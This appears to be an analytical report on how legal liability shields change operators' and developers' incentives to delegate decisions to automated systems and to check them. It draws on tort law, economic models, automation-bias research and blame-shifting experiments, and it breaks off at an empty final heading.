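# How liability shields change incentives to delegate decisions to automated systems

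## What a liability shield is and how it can affect the choice to automate

A liability shield is a legal rule that spares a person or firm from paying for some or all of a harm for which they would otherwise be liable. The US Congress has written such rules for vaccine makers, food donors, volunteers and gun sellers, among others. Shields also matter when people hand decisions to software. A landlord can let a screening program accept or reject tenants, a doctor can follow a program's reading of a scan, and a driver can let the car steer. If they owe nothing when the software errs, they have more reason to rely on it and less reason to check it. But a shield can also do good when fear of lawsuits keeps people from using software that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

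In this report, the operator is the person or firm that uses an automated system to make or inform decisions, and the developer is the firm that builds or supplies it. Delegation means letting the system make a decision, or routinely following its recommendation. Oversight is the effort spent checking the system before use, checking its outputs during use, and correcting it when it makes mistakes.

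### Liability and the forms of a shield

Much of the liability that a shield can cover comes from tort law, which provides remedies for wrongful injury. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says tort law serves to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. To win a negligence claim, an injured person ordinarily has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a recognized injury. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay for the harm however careful they were. A person hurt by a defective product can often recover from the seller on this basis. Statutes add other duties, such as not discriminating in housing, and a shield can also cover liability for breaching those.

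Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm that reasonable care fails to prevent, while under negligence the victim bears it. Negligence may therefore fail to restrain someone who does a risky thing carefully but too often, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*.

Immunity is the strongest form of shield because it bars the claim itself. *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) catalogues many federal shields, including a statute that prohibits certain lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over other people's misuse of a firearm. Unconditional immunity applies no matter how carelessly the protected party acted. Legislators can limit immunity by allowing suits over gross negligence or willful misconduct.

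An affirmative defense is a weaker shield because the lawsuit goes ahead, and the defendant defeats it by proving some further fact, such as that an outside auditor had certified the system. The defendant bears the burden of proof, according to USLegal's *Civil Procedure Affirmative Defenses Law and Legal Definition*, so an operator who hopes to use such a defense has good reason to keep records.

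Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats a point as settled unless the other side disproves it. The SAFETY Act of 2002 uses one to protect sellers of certain anti-terrorism technologies. Presumptions can work against defendants too. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), the policy analyst Iskandar Haykel suggests presuming an AI developer liable when a plaintiff shows that a system's departure from industry best practice caused the injury.

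A damage cap limits how much a defendant can owe without barring the claim. Congress capped damages in the Y2K Act for some lawsuits over the millennium computer bug.

"Safe harbor" is a looser phrase, which Black's Law Dictionary applies to any provision that protects against liability or penalty. *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2020) dates the metaphor to the 1950s. A narrower meaning, a shield available only to those who meet stated conditions, is more useful for thinking about incentives. The shield may be an immunity, a defense, a presumption or a cap.

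E-Verify, a federal database check on whether a new hire may legally work in the United States, shows how a safe harbor can encourage delegation. More than a million employers use it every year, and they face no penalty if a worker it clears later turns out to be ineligible. The rule does not oblige employers to reject someone the database fails to confirm, who may have changed their name and could settle the matter with a green card. But some employers may turn such people away to save the cost of training staff to examine other documents, the law professor Susan Morse observes in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025). She gives no count of how many do, but the mechanism is plain enough. Employers adopt the automated answer as their decision because the law protects them when they rely on it.

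### Whom a shield protects, what it covers and what it requires

Shields with the same legal form can have different effects depending on whom they protect. Herbosch works through the case of a doctor who uses an outside developer's system to read scans. A shield for the doctor weakens the doctor's reason to recheck a doubtful scan. A shield for the developer leaves that reason in place and may strengthen it, since only the doctor can then be sued, but it also removes one reason for the developer to make the system more accurate. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that Haykel discusses, would protect developers in roughly this way. If doctors can tell better systems from worse ones before they buy, those who have to pay for errors will pay more for a better system, which restores some of the developer's incentive to improve it.

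A shield that covers only automated decisions subsidizes delegation, because the operator pays nothing when a machine makes a mistake but full damages when an employee makes the same one. A shield that also covers human decisions, like the federal one for volunteers at nonprofit organizations, weakens the incentive to take care without adding this subsidy.

Shields also differ in what they require in return for protection. Some require nothing, while others require a form, a public disclosure, an outside audit, or proof that someone checked the decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding version, in which firms earn reduced penalties or immunity by finding their own violations through systematic audits, disclosing them promptly, and fixing them. Any condition can lead to sham compliance, where a firm meets the letter of the requirement without reducing the risk it was meant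 to reduce.

People do adjust their conduct to the letter of a rule. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special-education policies would not raise an audit flag if students in special education made up no more than 8.5% of the student body. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, Texas Law reports. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the share ended so close to the threshold that coincidence seems unlikely.

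### Delegation and oversight in a worked example

Economists who study accidents distinguish two decisions that liability affects. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes them as whether to engage in an activity, such as driving, and how much care to take, such as how fast to drive. With automated systems, the activity is delegating decisions to the system, and care means overseeing it. A shield can increase delegation while reducing oversight, or it can increase both, depending only on its terms.

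Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose an operator makes a long series of similar decisions, and each error does $1,000 of harm to someone else. Human review costs $10 a decision and has a 2% error rate, so the expected harm is $20 and the total cost to society is $30 per decision. Using the machine alone costs $1 and has a 4% error rate, for a total of $41. Using the machine with a person who checks closely enough to catch most of its errors costs $6 and has a 1% error rate, for a total of $16.

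The operator compares only the costs it pays itself. The table shows these costs under several rules, and the last column shows the resulting cost to society. "Full liability" here means strict liability under which every victim sues and collects.

| Rule | Human review | Machine alone | Machine with real check | Operator picks | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $30 | $41 | $16 | Checked machine | $16 |
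| Automated decisions immune | $30 | $1 | $6 | Unchecked machine | $41 |
| All decisions immune | $10 | $1 | $6 | Unchecked machine | $41 |
| Automated decisions immune if really checked | $30 | $41 | $6 | Checked machine | $16 |
| Automated decisions immune if operator files a $1 form | $30 | $2 | $7 | Unchecked machine plus form | $42 |

Full liability makes the operator's costs equal to society's, so the operator picks the checked machine. Immunity for automated decisions removes $40 from the operator's cost of the unchecked machine but only $10 from its cost of the checked one. The $5 check no longer saves the operator anything, so the operator drops it and victims bear the $40.

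Immunity for all decisions leads to the same choice, but by a smaller margin. The unchecked machine is now $9 a decision better for the operator than human review, down from $29 when only automated decisions were immune. If customers disliked the machine enough to cost the operator $15 a decision in lost business, the operator would still choose it under immunity for automated decisions alone, but not under immunity for all decisions.

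If immunity requires a real check, the operator faces costs of $6 with the check and $41 without it, so it picks the checked machine. A negligence rule would give the same two figures if courts counted a real check as reasonable care and never made mistakes about it. A safe harbor mostly adds certainty, because someone settles the standard before the harm occurs. If that standard is too weak and a $1 form satisfies it, the operator pays $2 and society pays $42, which is $1 more than under unconditional immunity.

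### When a shield improves matters

Human errors may often lead to lawsuits less reliably than machine errors do, although the example so far has assumed no difference. A clerk's hasty judgment can leave a victim with little evidence, while software may keep a log. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell includes the chance that an injurer escapes suit among four considerations for comparing liability with safety regulation.

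In the extreme case, nobody sues over human errors, so human review costs the operator $10 but costs society $30. If machine errors carry full liability, the checked machine costs the operator $16, so the operator keeps the human process, which makes twice as many errors. A shield conditional on a real check lowers the operator's cost of the checked machine to $6. The operator then switches, and the cost to society falls from $30 to $16. Unconditional immunity instead leads the operator to choose the unchecked machine, which raises the cost to society to $41.

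Full liability for machines can lead an operator to keep the worse process, human review, even when victims collect on some human errors. If they collect on a fraction *q* of those errors, human review costs the operator $10 + $20*q*, which is less than the $16 cost of automation when *q* is below 0.3.

A damage cap could also work, without anyone having to define a real check. With a cap of *C* dollars on each machine error, the checked machine costs the operator $6 + 0.01*C* and the unchecked machine costs $1 + 0.04*C*. The checked machine costs less than the unchecked one if *C* is above about $167, and less than human review that nobody sues over if *C* is below $400. Any cap between those amounts gives the best result. Haykel makes the related point that a cap preserves some deterrence while letting developers know the most they could owe.

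Where it is practical to hold people liable for human errors as well, doing so would achieve as much as a shield. Where it is not, there is a serious case for a shield. Herbosch argues that AI may already reduce harm in some uses, and that the law should encourage further improvement. The Congressional Research Service reports the general argument that protection from liability can encourage risky but socially desirable activities. It also reports the main objections, that injured people may go without compensation and that careless people lose a reason to be careful. Congress has sometimes tried to address both objections. Under its 1976 swine flu program, injured people sought payment from the government, which could in some circumstances recover the money from the manufacturer or health worker responsible.

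The effectiveness of a conditional shield depends on how well someone can specify and verify the check. Another of Shavell's four considerations is whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk. For AI, Haykel doubts that outside certifiers know enough yet. An audit could become obsolete within weeks or months, and private auditors may compete for paying clients by being lenient.

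### Automation bias

The example also assumes that an operator can buy a real check for $5. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, makes that doubtful. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. They cite earlier research that found more undue trust when a system's output was harder to verify.

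The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

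In the worked example, a reviewer who approves everything still costs $5 and catches nothing, bringing the total to $46 a decision, more than any other process. Something similar may be common in government. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that government policies for human oversight of algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. A shield conditional on human review could therefore reward a formality, even among operators who mean to comply.

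Liability can reduce automation bias only to the extent that the bias comes from a lack of effort, and how much of it does is unsettled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey concludes that a missing incentive to review recommendations properly may explain much of the effect. The radiologists don't fit that explanation well, since they were experts on a familiar task, though presumably their answers did not affect any patient's care. An experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), does support it, since people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so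 took extra effort. The size of the bias also appears to vary with how accountable people are for the result.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can establish whether real shields have the effects that the invented figures above illustrate. Formal economic models, like those figures, show what follows from stated assumptions, but not how large an effect is in practice. Experiments can isolate cause and effect by randomly assigning people to face more or less blame, but the stakes are usually small. In natural experiments, a change in law or circumstance exposes some decision-makers to less liability than others. These involve real stakes, but the decisions are not always automated.

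The histories of online platforms, credit reporting, housing and driver assistance are closer to the subject. They show how operators and developers behaved under particular liability rules, or how lawmakers proposed to change those rules, though much else was changing at the same time. Field studies of audits, self-reporting and compliance defenses can show whether a condition for protection changes conduct or only paperwork. Recent AI bills show what their drafters would require in exchange for protection, but not how firms would respond.

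## What economic models predict

Economic models of liability assume that people choose the course that costs them least, as the operator did in the $1,000 example. Given that assumption, a shield unsurprisingly weakens the incentive to check. The models are more informative about harder questions, such as who should pay when either the operator or the developer could have prevented an error, and what happens when a court cannot tell how carefully anyone checked.

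### Care and activity level

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains that under a negligence rule, a driver who takes proper care owes nothing to the pedestrians they still occasionally hit, and so has no reason to count that risk when deciding whether to drive. In business the same thing happens through prices. Taxi drivers who owe nothing for these accidents will charge too little, so people will take too many rides.

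Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) shows how much this can matter with a numerical example that compares liability rules. Each time a person does something risky, moderate care costs 3 and cuts expected accident losses from 15 to 10. The person's total benefit is 40 from doing it once, 60 from twice, 69 from three times and 71 from four times, and falls after that.

| Rule | Care taken | Times done | Benefit minus care and accident losses |
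|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Moderate | 2 | 34 |
| Negligence | Moderate | 3 | 30 |
| No liability | None | 4 | 11 |

Unconditional immunity has the same effect as no liability. A safe harbor that requires a real check can at best match a negligence rule. Under that rule, the operator checks every decision properly but still automates more decisions than it would if it had to pay for the errors that proper checking misses. In this example, the excess automation is a much smaller problem than the failure to check properly, though with other numbers it could be the larger one.

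Without a shield, many automated decisions would probably still not be subject to strict liability. Courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) argues against in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Software that thousands of landlords or doctors use is common. Some over-automation should therefore occur even without a shield.

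*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that choose how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying their work. In the model, as a firm's exposure to the cost of failures approaches zero, its verification budget falls to the minimum feasible level. This exposure comes from insurance requirements, disclosure rules and damage to reputation as well as lawsuits, so a liability shield may not remove all of it.

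Shavell's analysis also supports safe harbors, because courts sometimes misjudge whether someone took enough care. Suppose courts wrongly find a moderately careful person negligent a third of the time, but a highly careful person only 5% of the time. Including damages, moderate care then costs the person 6.3 on average and high care costs 5.45, so the person chooses high care, even though the extra precautions cost society more than they save. The same uncertainty may lead doctors to order needless tests, and Shavell suggests that it could also be important for firms using new technology. A safe harbor that set moderate care as the standard in advance would remove this incentive to take excessive care.

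### When the user alone should pay

Automated decisions usually involve both a developer and an operator, and both can reduce the risk of harm. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies the equivalent problem for ordinary products, such as a lawnmower that throws a stone into a neighbor's eye. The manufacturer chooses how much to spend on safety features, and the user chooses how much care to take.

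If the user can pay for all the harm and can see how safe the product is before buying it, making the user alone liable gives the best result. The user takes proper care and will pay extra for safety features that reduce their expected liability, so competing manufacturers supply those features. The user also buys the right amount, since the price plus their expected liability equals the full cost to society. Under these conditions, shielding the developer from liability does not worsen the outcome.

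The result changes when users cannot pay for the harm they cause. A person with few assets treats a large harm as if it cost only what they own, so they take too little care and won't pay for safety features that mostly protect other people. When users are alike, Hay and Spier's remedy is for the user to pay as much as they can and the manufacturer to pay the rest. The manufacturer then designs a safer product and includes the expected shortfall in the price.

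That remedy can price harmless users out of the market when users differ in how much harm they cause. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make, 99% of its users are harmless, and the remaining 1% each cause $300 of harm that they cannot pay for. The harmless users value the product at $12.99 and the harmful ones at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must charge everyone $13 to break even, and the harmless users stop buying. The price then rises to $310, and only the harmful users remain. Developers of general-purpose AI could face a similar problem, since they sell to many kinds of operators and may not know which are careless.

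### A model of checking an AI's advice

Hay and Spier's result assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is, which fits AI poorly. Developers often keep their training data and system designs secret, and an operator may know only roughly how accurate a system is. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this problem in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. Their results depend heavily on the numbers used, so the example below takes its numbers from one of their illustrations.

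An expert, such as a surgeon deciding whether to operate, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option is worth 0 and harms nobody. The risky option is worth *V* = 4 to the expert, but with probability *q* = 0.3 the circumstances are bad, and it then does *H* = 20 of harm to someone else and the expert loses *d* = 4 in reputation. Without further information, a liable expert expects to lose 3.2 from the risky option (4 − 0.3 × (20 + 4)), and so chooses the safe one.

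The expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The system's accuracy, *ρ*, is the probability that it has sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is right half the time. At *ρ* = 0.5, the system is therefore right 75% of the time. When it recommends the risky option, the expert can pay *k* = 0.2 to check the recommendation. The check detects a hallucination with probability *m* = 0.8 and never flags a sound recommendation.

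Suppose the AI's accuracy is 0.5 and circumstances are bad in 300 of 1,000 cases. The AI hallucinates in half of those 300 cases and recommends the risky option in half of the hallucinated cases, which produces 75 harmful recommendations. An expert who follows them without checking causes 75 × 20 = 1,500 units of harm, or 1.5 per case. An expert who checks catches 60 of the 75, which reduces the harm to 0.3 per case. In general, the expected harm per case is *Hq*(1 − *ρ*)/2 without checking and (1 − *m*) times that amount with checking.

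Checking also has costs, which total 680. Checking the AI's 600 recommendations of the risky option costs 120. The checks also expose 140 hallucinations that happened to give the right answer, and the expert loses 140 × 4 = 560 by discarding these along with the wrong ones. Each harmful choice the expert avoids saves whatever they would have owed the victim. (It also saves 4 of reputation, which offsets the 4 the risky option was worth.) An expert who would owe the full 20 therefore checks, because avoiding 60 such choices saves 1,200.

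In the same comparison, whether a liable operator checks the AI depends on the AI's accuracy. Below about 0.14, the operator refuses to use the AI. Between about 0.14 and about 0.89, it uses the AI and checks it. Above that, it follows the AI unchecked because errors are too rare to justify the cost of checking. An operator that could not check would refuse any AI less accurate than about 0.36, so checking also makes some weaker systems usable.

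If the developer pays instead, the operator does not check at any level of accuracy. The operator gains 4 from the risky option and loses 4 in reputation if it goes badly. At worst it breaks even, so it has no reason to pay for information that might stop it from taking that option.

### Comparing the liability rules

The developer can also raise accuracy above a publicly known baseline, *ρ*₀, but buyers cannot see whether it has. In this illustration, raising accuracy by *Δ* costs 5[*Δ*(1 + *ρ*₀)]². Buyers won't pay more for an improvement they cannot see, so a developer that isn't liable for harm makes none. A liable developer improves the system until a further gain in accuracy would cost more than it would save in damages.

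De Chiara and colleagues compare having no liability, making the operator liable, making the developer liable, and making the developer liable only if the operator checked. The effect of this last rule depends on whether a court can see what the check found or only that it took place. The table shows results from their formulas at a baseline accuracy of 0.5. Net value is the value of the risky choices minus harm, lost reputation, and spending on checks and accuracy.

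| Who pays for harm | What the operator does | Accuracy | Expected harm per case | Net value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Checks and acts on the result | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| Developer | Follows the AI unchecked | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Developer if operator checked, result visible | Checks and acts on the result | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.19 |
| Developer if operator checked, result hidden | Checks and ignores the result | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
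| Nobody | Follows the AI unchecked | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

When nobody pays for harm, net value is lowest and harm is highest, because the operator doesn't check and the developer doesn't improve the system. This result assumes the shield covers only choices the AI recommended. If the operator were also immune when it ignored the AI or never consulted it, it would take the risky option every time, and expected harm would be 6 per case. In this respect, a shield for automated decisions looks better in the model than a general one, because the operator has to follow the AI's warnings to stay protected.

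Shielding the operator does less harm if the developer becomes liable. Accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.63, which prevents some of the harm that the missing checks would have caught. At this baseline, expected harm is still more than three times as high as when the operator is liable.

Developer liability produces more net value than operator liability once the technology's baseline passes about 0.65, and more than the conditional rule with a visible result once it passes about 0.71. As the technology improves, checks find fewer errors but still cost money and discard lucky guesses, while a liable developer keeps improving the system. At a baseline of 0.8, net value is 2.19 under developer liability and 2.04 under operator liability, but expected harm per case is also higher, at 0.32 against 0.12. Victims are worse off in this range unless they actually receive full compensation. The baseline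 must pass about 0.89 before developer liability also reduces harm, because a liable operator would stop checking at that point too.

Better checking by customers can weaken a developer's incentive to improve accuracy. A liable developer with a baseline accuracy of 0.5 raises it by 0.13 if customers don't check, but by only 0.03 if they do, because their checks prevent most of the harm the developer would otherwise pay for.

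Some developers accept liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the developer to greater accuracy. Other developers instead warn users to verify the output, which may reduce the developer's responsibility.

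### When shielding the operator reduces adoption

A developer that must pay for the mistakes of customers who never check may prefer not to sell to them. In this example, a liable operator would buy the AI once the baseline reaches about 0.14, but a liable developer wouldn't profit from selling it until the baseline reaches about 0.23. Between those levels, shielding the operator keeps a useful system off the market.

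In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a liability shield cannot make an operator use the AI less at the same accuracy, although they describe a case where it does. They say the operator foresees that it won't bother to check the AI's output and fears for its reputation. But their own formulas rule the case out, since it requires a check that catches more than 100% of hallucinations. It is also impossible because lowering what the operator owes makes every way of using the AI at least as attractive as before, while refusing it is still worth 0.

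Reputation can, however, make a shielded operator check too much. Suppose the reputational loss is 20 instead of 4, with all else unchanged. A liable operator now refuses the AI below an accuracy of 0.25 and checks it from there up to 0.96. A shielded operator refuses it only below 0.10 and checks it up to 0.83. The shielded operator therefore checks an AI that is too unreliable to be worth using when accuracy is between 0.10 and 0.25, and skips worthwhile checks when accuracy is between 0.83 and 0.96.

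In the model, an operator who refuses the AI takes a safe option that harms nobody, so the only loss is the missed opportunity. This leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting a shield, which is that refusing the AI may keep an error-prone human process in place.

### Checks that only shift liability

The conditional rule performs best in the table when courts can see what the check found, but worse than ordinary developer liability when they cannot. In that case, the operator pays 0.2 for a check, learns that the AI hallucinated, and takes the risky option anyway because the record of the check makes the developer liable, so the check adds a cost without preventing any harm. A safe harbor that protected the operator on the same terms without making the developer pay would do even worse. By the same formulas, its net value would be 0.48, compared with 0.60 under no liability.

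Making the result of a check visible doesn't remove every perverse incentive. Suppose the chance of bad circumstances is 0.1, so that the risky option is worth taking even without the AI's advice. Checking a favorable recommendation then cannot change the decision, but the operator may still check to obtain the shield, which it loses only if the check exposes a hallucination. With an accuracy of 0.5, the protection is worth the 0.2 cost of checking if the check catches 50% of hallucinations, but not if it catches 80%, because the better check is more likely to cause the operator to lose the shield.

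De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that proving what a check found may be difficult, and that litigating over it could be unreasonably expensive. It may be even harder to prove that a reviewer paid the attention that makes a check useful. The EU AI Act requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to override it. As Bauer points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), nobody can see that ability in the system's output, and it decays precisely when the system is good. A log can show that a reviewer clicked "approve" but not whether they could have spotted an error. Bauer argues that a provider can credibly certify the ability only by agreeing to pay if things go wrong. If so, a shield that removes liability in exchange for evidence of oversight also removes the most convincing evidence, which is the provider's agreement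 to pay.

### Operators who trust the AI too much

The operators in these models judge the AI's accuracy correctly, given what they can know. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) examines what happens when users overestimate it. In this model, the AI predicts the state of the world, such as whether a patient has cancer. The user has to work out separately what follows, such as whether this patient would benefit from aggressive treatment, and chooses how much effort to put into this.

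Obidzinski and Oytana agree with Hay and Spier that a user who can pay should bear all the liability, provided users have no mistaken beliefs about the system. If users do have such beliefs, making the developer share the liability can be better, because the developer otherwise profits from those beliefs by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. That level may be too low or too high, depending on how much users think further investment improves the system. Sharing liability generally moves accuracy closer to the right level, and under some conditions it also leads users to put more effort into their own judgment.

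This weakens the case for shielding developers. The benefit comes from the developer's share of the liability, so shielding operators would not necessarily cure automation bias. A court also could not simply impose a standard of care on the user, because it cannot observe the user's effort.

Making the developer pay for harm can also restrict access. In Obidzinski and Oytana's *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), drivers of a more autonomous car need to take over less often, but they are less attentive and cause more harm when they take over. Three quarters of drivers know this about themselves. If the maker of the more autonomous car pays for all the harm, it earns 1 per potential customer by selling to everyone at a price of 32, but 2 by selling only to the self-aware drivers at 42. The higher price leaves the other quarter of drivers with ordinary cars. By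 the paper's figures, that raises the cost to society from 39 to 48 per driver, which is more than the 41 it would be if everyone used a less autonomous car.

### Doctors who avoid AI

Liability can discourage the use of AI in the cases where it would help most. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh model a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. Under the legal rule they describe as prevailing, a doctor who gives the standard treatment is not liable even if it harms the patient, but one who gives the nonstandard treatment may be. The AI's recommendation can then serve as evidence for either side.

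A doctor who is nearly certain what to do has good reason to use the AI, because insurance pays for it and its recommendation will probably match the doctor's own. If it doesn't, the doctor can ignore it. As the doctor becomes less certain, a mismatch becomes more likely. Overruling the AI then becomes legally risky, so the doctor may prefer not to consult it. As a result, the doctor overuses the AI in easy cases and may avoid it in harder ones. A more accurate AI can make this worse for some patients, because ignoring its advice becomes riskier for the doctor.

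One way to protect doctors who follow the AI is to hold them liable for harm only when they depart from its recommendation. Dai and Singh find that this rule reduces both overuse and underuse of the AI for some patients but increases them for others, so neither rule is better in all cases. Liability does deter useful automation in their model, but shielding doctors who follow the AI does not reliably solve the problem. Changing how insurers pay may reduce overuse, which is lower in the model when the insurer pays for the AI only if the doctor follows its advice.

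### When victims cannot collect

Most of these results assume that the liable party can pay and that victims receive full compensation. If either assumption fails, a legally liable operator may behave as if it had a liability shield.

In De Chiara and colleagues' example, at an accuracy of 0.5, checking 1,000 cases costs the operator 680 and avoids 60 harmful choices. The operator therefore checks only if it expects to pay more than about 11.3 for each harmful choice. An operator with assets of 11 would stop checking, even though the law makes it liable for the full harm of 20, and expected harm would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per case. A damage cap of 11 would have the same effect, while a cap of 12 would preserve the incentive to check.

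Unreliable enforcement works like insolvency, as Hay and Spier note in passing. If the operator in this example can pay in full but only some victims sue and win, it stops checking once fewer than about 57% of victims do so. More accurate systems need stronger enforcement to keep the operator checking, because each check finds fewer errors. At an accuracy of 0.8, the required share is about 74%.

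It is doubtful whether AI cases will reach such levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Liability may also fall on the wrong party. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person who gives final approval faces liability, but whoever designed the faulty retrieval or memory component does not. Where enforcement is already this weak, removing liability by statute would change incentives less than the models suggest, and repealing a shield would not be enough to restore the incentive to check.

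Shavell discusses several ways to deal with defendants who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets, regulate the risky conduct directly, or hold a wealthier party liable if it has some control over whoever causes the harm. Each has drawbacks. For example, an asset requirement can exclude a small operator whose use of AI would do a lot of good and little damage, and the success of direct regulation depends on how well the regulator understands the risk.

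Damages can also be too high. If the operator in the example expected to pay 40 for each harm of 20, perhaps because it feared a hostile jury, it would refuse any AI with an accuracy below about 0.28, even though systems between 0.14 and 0.28 would be worth using with checks. Capping damages at the actual harm would lead the operator to use these systems without weakening its incentive to check them.

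## Experiments on delegation, blame and juries

The models assume that people respond to what they expect to pay when something goes wrong. Experimenters have tested part of this assumption by letting participants punish one another with real money and recording who delegates the decision to someone or something else. Other researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical malpractice cases, which gives some idea of how juries would treat doctors who follow or overrule an AI system.

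### Delegating to escape punishment

The clearest evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment comes from delegation to other people. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. One student, the dictator, chose how to divide 20 points worth about $2.40 each. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave 9 each to the dictator and a second player, the delegate, and 1 each to two receivers. In most versions, the dictator could let the delegate choose instead. In some sessions, one receiver could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

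When receivers couldn't punish anyone, 6 of 35 dictators delegated, compared with 20 of 36 when receivers could. Delegating left dictators better off because receivers mostly blamed whoever made the final choice. On average, receivers took 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split directly. If the delegate chose it, they took 3.96 from the delegate and only 1.31 from the dictator. A dictator could expect to finish with 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by choosing the fair split and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one. Dictators seem to have learned this from experience. In a separate ten-round version, they delegated 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

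Abolishing punishment cut delegation by more than two thirds, because dictators no longer had a penalty to avoid. Less liability therefore does not always lead to more delegation. The sessions without punishment resemble immunity for all decisions, while those with punishment resemble a partial shield for delegated decisions alone, since delegating reduced the penalty. The experiment supports the earlier distinction between shields that cover only automated decisions and shields that also cover human ones.

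Delegation did not make the receivers worse off. With punishment available, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split when the dictator could delegate, and 38% when the dictator could not. The delegates knew that receivers could punish them, and 12 of the 20 chose the fair split. Nobody can fine software, so delegating to a machine removes this safeguard unless someone else, such as the developer, is held responsible for what the machine does.

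Delegating to a random device shifted less blame than delegating to a person. In another version, dictators could delegate only to a computerized die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, more than twice what they took when a human delegate chose unfairly, but well below the 4.64 they took from dictators who chose unfairly themselves. Oexl and Grossman's *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013) found that dictators could shift blame even to a person who had only unfair options. This intermediary drew extra punishment when picking between two unfair outcomes, but not when they could only start a random draw. Delegating to an AI system may therefore shift more blame if people think the system makes choices than if they see it as a random device.

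### Machines as scapegoats

Experiments with actual machines have produced weaker and more mixed results. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university each worked on ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether a stranger's pay would depend on the participant's own answers or on a stand-in's. The stand-in was another person for about half of the participants and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The strangers could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the participant had delegated and whether the answer was right.

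When the answer was wrong, strangers still gave an average bonus of €1.30 to people who had used the algorithm and €0.85 to people who had relied on their own work. With a human stand-in instead of the algorithm, the gap was only about €0.10. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment, but the evidence that machines do this better than human stand-ins is thin. The first gap is statistically significant and the second isn't, but this doesn't establish that the two gaps differ. Based on the reported p-values, a difference at least this large between them would arise by chance about one time in five.

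Participants did not exploit the leniency either. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had got many puzzles wrong, which is a good reason to delegate.

Advice may shift blame in much the same way whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which people punished selfish decision-makers less if they had received selfish advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous, than if they had received no advice. People considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when the advice came from an AI rather than a person, but did not punish them differently.

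People may also delegate to spare their conscience. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) studied this in a game without punishment. Participants in Jena, mostly students, chose between €10 for everyone and a split that gave them €12 and a recipient €2. Some decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that matched how often earlier participants had chosen each option. When the decision was shared, the selfish split took effect only if both sides chose it. Of the 399 participants, about 61 in each version made the decision.

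People who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a 100-point scale, than people who decided alone. Replacing the other person with a computer made no significant difference to how responsible for the outcome or how guilty they felt, or to how often they were selfish. The experiment had so few decision-makers that it could have missed a modest effect. Still, these experiments should have found clearer signs if machines gave people a much better excuse than other people do.

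### Asking a machine to cheat

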